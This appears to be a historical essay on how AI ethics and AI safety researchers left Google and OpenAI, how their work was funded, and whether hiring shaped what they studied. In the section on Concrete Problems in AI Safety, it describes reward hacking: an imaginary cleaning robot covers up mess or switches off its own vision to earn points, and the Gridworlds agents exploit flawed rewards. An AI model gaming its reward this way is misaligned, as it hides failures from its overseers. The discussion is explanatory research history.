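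"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the environmental harm of training large language models. Earlier researchers had estimated that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The people most threatened by climate change would often benefit little from these models. Rising seas may cover much of the Maldives, for example, but nobody was building models of this size for Dhivehi, the country's language.

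A huge collection of text can also represent a narrow range of people. The text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Cleaning the text could make this worse. The builders of one dataset threw out every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them about sex, and must have lost many pages by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document, which built on Gebru's earlier work on datasheets.

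The title comes from Bender and colleagues' name for a language model, a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. A model learns from text alone which words tend to go together, so in their view it has no access to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to language that somebody intended. Bender and colleagues feared that people would trust fluent text that nobody was accountable for. Israeli police had once arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them".

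"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked researchers to plan before building language models, not to give them up. It suggested, for example, holding a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The paper also doubted that beating language tests with ever larger models would bring anyone closer to general language understanding. That doubt has held up poorly, because the most capable AI systems of the following years grew out of these models. The paper's points about whose writing the models learn from, and who suffers from their mistakes, did not depend on that doubt.

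### How Gebru and Mitchell left

Just before Thanksgiving 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google's research division, told Gebru in a video meeting to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its five Google authors. Gebru refused by email. She set out conditions and wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would find a suitable last day at the company. In Hirschman's terms, she was using the threat of exit to strengthen her voice.

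On 2 December one of Gebru's staff texted her that Google had accepted her resignation. Kacholia then wrote to her that Google could not meet her conditions and that she should leave immediately. Google chose the date she left, but says that she resigned in her email. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

Dean defended the decision by writing that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing bias in language models. The published version does discuss finding bias far more than reducing it, so he had some grounds for this criticism. But reviewers normally ask authors to fix such omissions.

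Dean also complained that the authors had submitted the paper without giving Google the usual time to review it. This is less convincing, because Google did not enforce the rule evenly. In a resignation letter published in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022), Alex Hanna cited an article by staff activists which found that Google had approved nearly half of papers with a day or less to spare. Dean had written that social scientists and ethicists helped to review papers. Hanna, one of the few social scientists on the staff, called this "patently false".

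The Ethical AI team asked managers to bring Gebru back in a more senior job, and Mitchell drafted an apology for Dean to make. She also used a program to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Google said an investigation had found that she broke its code of conduct and security policies by removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

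Someone familiar with the case told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been copying emails in which she and Gebru discussed discrimination. Emails about colleagues' behaviour may well contain private information about them, so both descriptions could be true. Mitchell belonged to the new Alphabet Workers Union, which had said it was worried that Google was retaliating against her.

Google fired Mitchell the day after announcing that Marian Croak, a prominent Black vice-president, would lead most of its work on responsible AI. Samy Bengio, whom the team had come to see as an ally, resigned in April. Hanna said the team was in a "holding pattern".

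The paper came out at the FAccT conference in March 2021. One of its four named authors was "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". In a note at the end, the authors said that seven people had written it and that an employer had made some of them remove their names. In a talk that September, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credited all seven, including Mitchell and three other Google researchers, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

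On the first anniversary of her departure, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She told Wired that she wanted to build an independent institution "instead of fighting from the inside". Hanna left Google to join her in February 2022, as did Dylan Baker, an engineer on the Ethical AI team.

### The departures from OpenAI

Amodei's exit looked much friendlier. OpenAI (2020) said that he and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, thanked him and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the project's founders. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shared the news and asked what the new project was.

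Anthropic was founded to build large AI systems and study how to make them safer. By June 2021 it employed at least eleven people from OpenAI, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). One was Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, OpenAI's former vice-president of safety and policy. Seven people left OpenAI to start the company, according to a later article on the 80,000 Hours careers site, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80000_Hours and Koehler, 2024).

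It is unclear how many of the eleven came from OpenAI's safety teams. Anthropic (2021) listed its staff's earlier research, which included learning from human preferences, the inner workings of neural networks, and how models improve as they grow. OpenAI's safety teams had worked on all three. But the list also included GPT-3, which OpenAI had just begun selling access to, so the people who left were probably not all safety specialists.

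Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it was not focusing enough on safety, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima adds that Anthropic's founders had also quarrelled with others at OpenAI over power and credit. The Decoder reported that Amodei had clashed with Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, since 2016 and had tried to limit his influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei also felt overlooked, for example when OpenAI left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

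Altman has since explained the loss of safety researchers by telling The New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Amodei was reluctant to argue about it in June 2026. Business Today (2026) quoted him saying that the market and public opinion would "speak louder than any drama".

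These reasons are compatible, because someone who feels ignored by a company's leaders is unlikely to trust them with a technology he considers dangerous. But the public knows much less about the arguments inside OpenAI than about those at Google. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Former employees' silence is therefore poor evidence that they left on good terms, whether or not Anthropic's founders signed such an agreement.

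### Paying for an exit

Anthropic raised about 33 times as much as DAIR in its first round of funding.

| | Anthropic | DAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2021 | December 2021 |
| Amount | $124 million | $3.7 million |
| Kind of money | Investment in a company | Grants to a research institute |
| Funders | Jaan Tallinn (lead), James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt and others | The Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center |
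| Early plans | Research on large AI systems, which needs a lot of computing | Five researchers to be hired within a year |

The details of DAIR's funding come from The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) and Bloomberg's *Timnit Gebru’s New Research Group Wants to Free AI*.

Each group got money from people and foundations that had already supported its field, so the networks that had helped people get these jobs also helped them leave. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Viktoriya Krakovna, and Moskovitz had been one of OpenAI's main donors. MacArthur had helped pay for the first FAT* conference, and both MacArthur and Ford had supported Data & Society.

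The funding gap partly reflects what the two groups wanted to do. Anthropic needed expensive computers to build large models, whereas DAIR's first fellow, Raesetje Sefala, could stay in South Africa and use satellite images to study the lasting effects of apartheid on where people live. Anthropic's backers could also hope to make money. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried led its second funding round, when the company had about 40 staff.

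Gebru thought the gap was also political. She wrote in the Guardian that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, so she could lose a funder by speaking out, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did invest in Anthropic, but five foundations had backed Gebru within a year of her public fight with Google. Her stronger point was that two-year grants might stop if she kept annoying powerful people. She did not want to rely on them, and she hoped to earn some of DAIR's income from consulting.

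### How the recruiting networks reacted

The departures hurt Google's standing with the people it had been recruiting. Some candidates declined interviews, and three affinity groups, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, stopped accepting sponsorship from Google. Black in AI's decision was especially awkward because Dean had first approached Gebru at one of the group's dinners. In March 2022, The Rockefeller Foundation announced $300,000 for Black in AI and nearly $200,000 for DAIR (*Grants to Black in AI and DAIR*, 2022). It is unknown how many candidates turned Google down, or whether it found others just as good.

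Effective altruists did not turn against OpenAI in the same way when Amodei left. 80,000 Hours became more wary of the company only after two later events. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024, several senior members resigned from its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. They complained of a lack of support, and OpenAI had reportedly not given the team the computing power it had promised.

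*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) accused OpenAI of "manipulativeness, recklessness" and failing to prioritise work against threats to human survival. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI jobs, but only in information security and direct safety work, which it argued could be useful even at a company that was making things more dangerous overall.

The charity 80,000 Hours rewrote its general advice. An earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed among the advantages "many roles" that could reduce the risks from AI and a chance to shape a laboratory's approach to governance and security. By August 2024 "many" had become "some", and 80000_Hours and Koehler warned readers that influencing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join it. They also added the drawback that pay and social pressure might make it harder to think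 objectively about risk.

80,000 Hours still thought some people should take these jobs. It told them to keep friends outside the company, stay in touch with other people working on safety, and be financially and psychologically ready to quit. This is close to telling recruits not to be fully loyal to their employer. Someone with savings and outside friends also has less to lose by resigning.

The two networks may have reacted differently because they had different things to give up. An affinity group could refuse Google's money and still hold its workshop. 80,000 Hours thought that some of the world's most important safety jobs were at the companies it worried about, so a boycott would have meant abandoning part of its purpose. It also disclosed a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, was married to Daniela Amodei, who owned equity in both OpenAI and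 Anthropic.

### Whom the staff were loyal to

Some departing staff's statements fit the common view. Hanna described managers yelling at her and her colleagues for pointing out that products were harming a marginalised group. In *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), DAIR promised research rooted in researchers' own communities. Amodei thanked Anthropic's investors for supporting "this mission".

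Google's ethics staff also defended themselves and one another. They complained about harassment, job levels and Gebru's dismissal at least as often as about any product. Dylan Baker wrote most warmly about the Ethical AI team and organising with the Alphabet Workers Union. Google hired Baker, who had not come from fairness research, in 2017 through a residency in which new computing graduates did an engineer's job for lower pay on a fixed-term contract. By Hanna and Baker's account, several years of working at Google did far more to turn Baker against the company than any earlier allegiance.

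Mitchell was also more loyal to Google than is commonly thought. She had hoped to stay for years. By her own account, she expected discrimination there but joined anyway because she thought she could change AI only from inside. She also drafted an apology for Dean, which suggests she still hoped the company could put things right.

The ethics and safety camps also had some contact with each other. In "Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues cited Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI for the finding that the computing used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years. They also thanked Jack Clark, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI.

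Treatment at work partly explains both departures. Mitchell and Amodei each complained of being left out of meetings, although only Mitchell attributed it to sexism. Seniority also affected how people left. Amodei was a vice-president who had helped to direct OpenAI's main research, so he could choose when to go and take other senior people with him. Gebru led about a dozen people, and a vice-president could order her to withdraw a paper. She and Amodei might have left differently even if they had shared the same loyalties.

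Access to money affected when people left. Hanna stayed at Google for 14 months after Gebru's departure, then left two months after DAIR opened. She had thought poorly of Google for some time, but now she had a job to go to. Hiring networks probably influenced where people went and who funded their work more than why they wanted to leave.

The people who stayed are harder to study. Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson let their names be removed from the paper. They may have felt loyal to Google, needed their salaries or thought they could do more good there, but nothing they published at the time shows why. Some Google researchers told Bloomberg they were more hopeful about their prospects but declined to be quoted, so the public account comes mostly from the angriest people.

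Jan Leike and Amodei had many of the same contacts and worried about the same risks, but in the winter of 2020–21 Amodei's group left OpenAI and Leike then joined it from DeepMind. Leike stayed for more than three years and led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. By 2024, OpenAI's treatment of the team had changed. Leike resigned that May and joined Anthropic, and John Schulman followed him there from OpenAI in August, according to Fortune (2024).

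### Staff protest in 2026

Google employees have continued to protest about the company's customers. In 2024 Google fired 28 workers, and then about 20 more, after sit-ins against a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government and military, Tech Policy Press reported. Early in 2026, 1,500 Google workers signed up to a new protest after violent immigration raids in the United States. These campaigns drew on the wider workforce, so employees outside the ethics teams were also concerned about people whom technology might harm.

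Employees worried about advanced AI also began to protest in large numbers. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Hirschman's two categories do not quite cover this protest, because the signatories kept their jobs but took their complaint to the government, perhaps because they thought no single company would slow down while its rivals carried on.

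On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Amodei and the colleagues who founded Anthropic with him had left OpenAI less than six years earlier, partly over similar concerns about safety.

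Neither the letter nor the Axios report separates people by how they were hired. The companies had grown so much since 2020 that most signatories probably joined after that year. Some may have come through effective altruism, but others may have become worried only after seeing what the new models could do, much as Catherine Olsson became concerned about AI's long-term effects after joining OpenAI.

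## Whether hiring shaped what the teams studied

Jan Leike was interested in AGI safety years before DeepMind hired him. His case suggests selection, in which a team studies a question because it hired people who already cared about it. Catherine Olsson mostly became interested in the long-term effects of AI after she joined OpenAI. Her case is closer to socialisation, in which people learn from their colleagues which questions are worth studying. A third possibility is assignment, in which a company tells its staff what to work on.

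The dates when people worked on a question help distinguish these explanations. If selection is the explanation, people should have worked on the question before they took the job, and should keep working on it when they change employers. If it is assignment, people with very different backgrounds should end up working on the same question at the same company, and drop it when their managers lose interest. If it is socialisation, people should become interested in the question after they arrive, without a manager telling them to work on it.

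A company and a recruit can both have chosen what the recruit studies. For example, a manager who wants research on fairness may hire someone who already does it.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

On the safety side, the best test is a paper from June 2016, before OpenAI had a safety team. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from a badly designed AI system. They described five research problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

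- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns points when it sees no mess covers the mess up, or switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask people about every object it finds.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out different ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
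- **Distributional shift:** a robot that learned its job in an office does something dangerous in a factory.

In the first two cases, the designer has written down the wrong goal. In the third, the designer knows the right goal, but checking it takes too much work. In the last two, the goal is right, but the robot does harm while it is still learning or because it learned in a different setting from the one it works in.

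These problems are harder than they look. If designers penalised the robot for changing anything in the room, to stop it breaking vases, it would also try to stop people from changing anything. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but that fails when doing nothing is dangerous, such as when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. If they penalised the robot for being in a position to do damage, it might smash the vase straight away to remove the option of breaking it later.

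In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and his co-authors showed that they knew about fairness research but left it to others. They wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but that accidents were a different class of problem. Near the end of the paper, they listed fairness and privacy among several related topics, cited six works on discrimination, and expected a "fruitful intersection" with research on accidents.

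The six authors had little training in common. Amodei had studied physics, Paul Christiano was still working on a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and Chris Olah had no degree. Olah, Amodei, and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, and Christiano at Berkeley.

They had more in common socially. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disclosed that four of them were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano. The paper's acknowledgements include Karnofsky and Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, but also Jeff Dean, Ian Goodfellow and other well-known machine learning researchers, so the safety community was not the paper's only audience.

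The dates suggest that OpenAI, at least, hired people who had already chosen their research problems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew partly on informal posts that two of its authors had already written. Amodei joined OpenAI about a month after the paper appeared, and Christiano followed in 2017. They then worked on the backflip experiment, which was an attempt at scalable oversight, a problem they had chosen before they were hired. The experiment trained a program to predict human judgements that were too expensive to collect every time.

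Some researchers also pursued the same questions for years. Schulman and Steinhardt returned to the subject in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), by which time Steinhardt had moved from Stanford to Berkeley. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru both kept their interest in biased software when they moved from Microsoft to Google, and Gebru later took hers to her own institute. If employers had set these questions, they would probably have changed when the researchers moved.

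### Two questions about one fault

Amodei became interested in safety partly because he saw existing systems fail. In a podcast that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, he said he had worked on speech recognisers that did very well on unaccented American speakers but terribly on accented or noisy speech. His worry about systems that fail unpredictably grew when Google's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on superintelligence and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study the kind of systems that people were already building.

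Mitchell had started from a very similar fault in the image-description software she was training at Microsoft. She and Amodei were both technical researchers at large companies who had seen software treat people of colour badly. Mitchell went on to ask how to make software work equally well for different groups, while Amodei asked how to stop a system from failing when its surroundings change.

An experiment proposed in "Concrete Problems" shows how much those questions differ. Amodei and his co-authors suggested building a speech recogniser that stays well calibrated on accented speech, even if its results are not good. When a calibrated system is 60% sure of a word, it is right 60% of the time. Suppose it gets about 95% of the words right for one group of speakers and 60% for another, and reports its confidence correctly for both. It would pass the test even though it barely works for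 the second group.

Suppose another recogniser gets 20% of words wrong for both groups and is always certain that it is right. It treats the groups equally but fails Amodei's test. Google's ethics team would also have asked who sorted people into these groups and how, a question that better calibration would not answer. Alex Hanna, Remi Denton and their colleagues asked this about racial data.

Google employed both Amodei and Mitchell in 2016, so a difference between companies can't explain why they chose different questions. But Google treated the two subjects differently. Amodei and his co-authors thanked the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish their safety paper, while managers held up Google's first fairness paper for months that same year. The safety paper used hypothetical examples, such as a robot breaking a vase, which were unlikely to embarrass anyone. In *Bringing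 Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called the paper's five problems "minor issues today". Google could influence research without assigning questions, by making some much easier to publish on than others.

### Similar degrees on opposite sides

People with similar training went into both ethics and safety work, which suggests that their degrees did not decide what they studied. Denton and Leike both had doctorates in machine learning, but Denton studied racial categories with Hanna, while Leike trained agents on human judgements. Andrew Zaldivar, who wrote papers with Google's ethics researchers, had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and Amodei had worked on models of the brain. Kristian Lum and Viktoriya Krakovna were both statisticians. Lum tested policing software for a human-rights group, and Krakovna joined DeepMind's safety team.

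The researchers' networks and motives are a better guide to what they studied than their training in statistics. Krakovna had co-founded an institute to reduce threats to human survival before DeepMind hired her. Lum worked for an organisation that used statistics to document abuses. Their statistics courses did not give them these concerns, but it is hard to say whether the people around them did or whether the concerns led them to those people.

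This argument has two problems. With dozens of people to choose from, anyone could find a few convenient pairs, and nobody has compared all the recruits. The name of a degree also doesn't show what the student worked on. Gebru spent her doctorate using street photographs to estimate the income and race of people in American neighbourhoods, and Leike spent his on an ideal agent that nobody could build. Her research required her to think about race, which he could have avoided in his. Still, students often choose their thesis subjects, so this difference may be another sign of what they already cared about.

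Training mattered more in some cases. A computer scientist could have wondered where racial labels come from, but Hanna knew the sociological research on the subject and could ask her old adviser for evidence.

### Taking up the other side's question

Some people worked on questions that one would not have predicted from their networks. Iason Gabriel, who had written about the critics of effective altruism, took up alignment at DeepMind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report he led there, reuses the cleaning robot example to explain what can go wrong with an AI system. On the safety side, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI suggested an experiment on racial discrimination in hiring, and Olsson thought unfair software was already a safety failure.

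Selection explains Gabriel's move poorly if it means that a researcher's network supplies the question, but better if it means that the researcher brings a method. Gabriel brought political philosophy to DeepMind, where colleagues were trying to make machines follow human intentions, and he asked whose intentions the machines should follow. He might never have written about alignment if he had been at a university, but an engineer working on alignment would probably not have written about John Rawls.

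Pedro Ortega may be a clearer case of a team influencing a recruit. He had no known tie to the safety community before he joined DeepMind's safety team. He then co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) with Leike, Krakovna and others. The paper adopted most of the 2016 list, testing agents in small grids for problems with side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the reward they were given, but they failed the tests in which that reward left out something the designers wanted. Ortega may have taken up these problems because his colleagues were working on them, or he may have joined because he already found them interesting.

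Google's managers influenced Gebru's choice of subject at least once, when she turned to large language models in 2020 at Dean's suggestion. But she came up with the question of whether the models were too big herself, and Google did not want her to publish on it.

In product companies, assignments probably shaped what teams studied more than hiring did. Most of the ethics owners in Metcalf and colleagues' small sample came from computing, and their work depended heavily on the latest scandal and on what other departments had left undone.

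Socialisation can also happen before a company meets a candidate. Rethink Priorities analysed a 2019 survey of effective altruists and found that 42% had changed the cause they focused on since joining the movement. Of those, 54%, or more than a fifth of all respondents, had moved towards protecting the long-term future. A laboratory that later hired one of them would count that person's existing worry about AI as selection, even though the movement had persuaded them earlier.

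Rethink Charity, which ran the survey, had the same problem when it looked at employment. People who had worked at effective altruist organisations gave AI risk a higher priority than other respondents did. The survey could not show whether the jobs attracted people who already held this view or led people to adopt it. Finding out would require interviewing the same people before and after they were hired, which nobody did for the company teams either.

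Amodei thought recruits' interests largely decided what the field explored. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, he gave research on complicated goals as an example of the work he wanted to see. Most AI research had gone into making predictions and taking actions, because many useful goals, such as winning at Go, are easy to state. He wanted research on complicated goals to catch up before the other two areas got too far ahead.

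### Who writes papers with whom

In the largest study of the division, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 216 keywords associated with safety or ethics and used a language model to discard papers about other topics, which left 6,442. They found that 83.1% of the co-authorship ties in these papers joined people from the same side.

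Homophily is the tendency to associate with similar people. Suppose that in ten pairs of co-authors, four pairs have two safety researchers, four have two ethics researchers, and two have one of each. Eight of the ten pairs match, so homophily is 80%. If the two groups were the same size and people picked co-authors at random, it would be about 50%.

The division may be less deep than the 83.1% figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller also classed 51% of the authors with two or more papers as mixed, meaning their work matched keywords from both lists. Only 27% were purely safety authors and 22% purely ethics.

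The paper does not explain how it counted the mixed authors' ties. It reports homophily of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which produces exactly 83.1% overall if every tie is between two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, with no mixed category. So it seems either to have left out the mixed authors' ties or to have assigned each mixed author to one side. Leaving out their ties would ignore half of the regular authors, and assigning them to one side would treat people who may have divided their work almost evenly as specialists.

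The keyword lists also overlap. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so the phrase "AI transparency" could by itself make a paper count as mixed. Keywords alone let in so many irrelevant papers that Roytburg and Miller added the language model, whose judgments matched those of human checkers more than 90% of the time. But the keywords still determined which side a paper and its authors were on. Coauthors share all the keywords of a paper they write together, which makes them more likely to be put in the same group, so some of the homophily comes from the method.

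Another of their results makes the two camps look less cohesive. They measured what share of author pairs could be linked through a chain of up to five co-authorships. The share was 23.6% for two safety researchers and 15% for two ethics researchers. For one researcher from each side, it was 16.9%, below the 21.5% they would expect by chance. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly easier to link to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, perhaps because people in ethics came from so many disciplines.

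The separation is probably real, since these problems would not create all of it. But the study can't show that hiring caused it. The data begin in 2020, after Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had staffed their first teams, and they cover universities as well as companies. Separate conferences or people's preference for co-authors who work on the same subject could have produced the same pattern.

### Who belonged to the two communities

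Nobody surveyed the company teams, so the demographic evidence comes from the communities around them. Effective altruism has yearly surveys, including Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* and *EA Survey 2020*. For ethics, Acuna and Liang's *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (2021) compared authors at two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, with those at ten computer science conferences.

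| Group | Sample | Men | White | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2018 | 2,607 people | 67% | 89% | Rethink Charity |
| Effective altruists, 2019 | 2,513 people | 71% | 87% | Rethink Charity |
| Effective altruists, 2020 | 2,166 people | 71% | 83%, or 76% who chose only "white" | Rethink Priorities |
| AI ethics authors, 2018–20 | 381 papers | 68% | 52% | Acuna and Liang |
| Computer science authors, 2018–20 | 14,179 papers | 79% | 37% | Acuna and Liang |

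The effective altruists chose to answer a survey that reached them mainly through the movement's own newsletters and websites, so nobody knows how well they represent other effective altruists. They are an even poorer guide to safety teams, because only 13 of the 1,206 people who described their skills in 2019 had at least three years' work or graduate study in technical AI safety.

Acuna and Liang used a model to guess authors' gender and race from their names. Guessing race this way produces the kind of racial label that Hanna and her colleagues warned about. Geography partly explains their most surprising result, that ethics authors were more often white than computer scientists. Authors in China made up 19% of the computer science total but appeared only eight times at the ethics conferences, where 74% of authors were in the United States. Black authors made up 3.4% of authors at the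 ethics conferences and 2.7% at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The figures don't support the conclusion that white men study superintelligence and everyone else studies discrimination. About two-thirds of the authors at the ethics conferences were men, close to the share among effective altruists. Rethink Priorities found in 2020 that, among effective altruists, respondents who were not men gave more support to near-term causes than men did. But among the more engaged members, who seem more likely to have looked for safety jobs, men and others supported long-term causes equally.

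Politics does not separate the two communities very well either. In 2019, 72% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left or centre left, and most of the few fairness researchers who answered a similar question called themselves liberal. Moral theory may matter more. About 81% of the effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Someone who compares causes by the number of people affected can easily come to worry about human extinction. It is unclear how many fairness researchers would have agreed with the effective altruists.

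Personal experience seems to have influenced some researchers' questions, in ways that percentages don't show. Tafesse, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, studied three conferences in 2022 and argued that scholars of colour had done much to set the agenda of AI ethics, although few of them attended these conferences. Their examples include Gebru and Joy Buolamwini's study of facial analysis software and Inioluwa Deborah Raji's work on audits. Tafesse and colleagues thought that people's lives can inform their research, but objected to treating identity as expertise. One interviewee described a panel whose moderator asked the panellists of colour only about race, whatever they worked on.

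A company that hired on that assumption would make the same mistake as the moderator. Gebru was a computer vision expert and Raji was a programmer, and both could have worked on something else. Raji began to doubt her career in AI after working on a biased image filter. Amodei had worried about what more powerful systems might do after a similar failure in Google's photo software.
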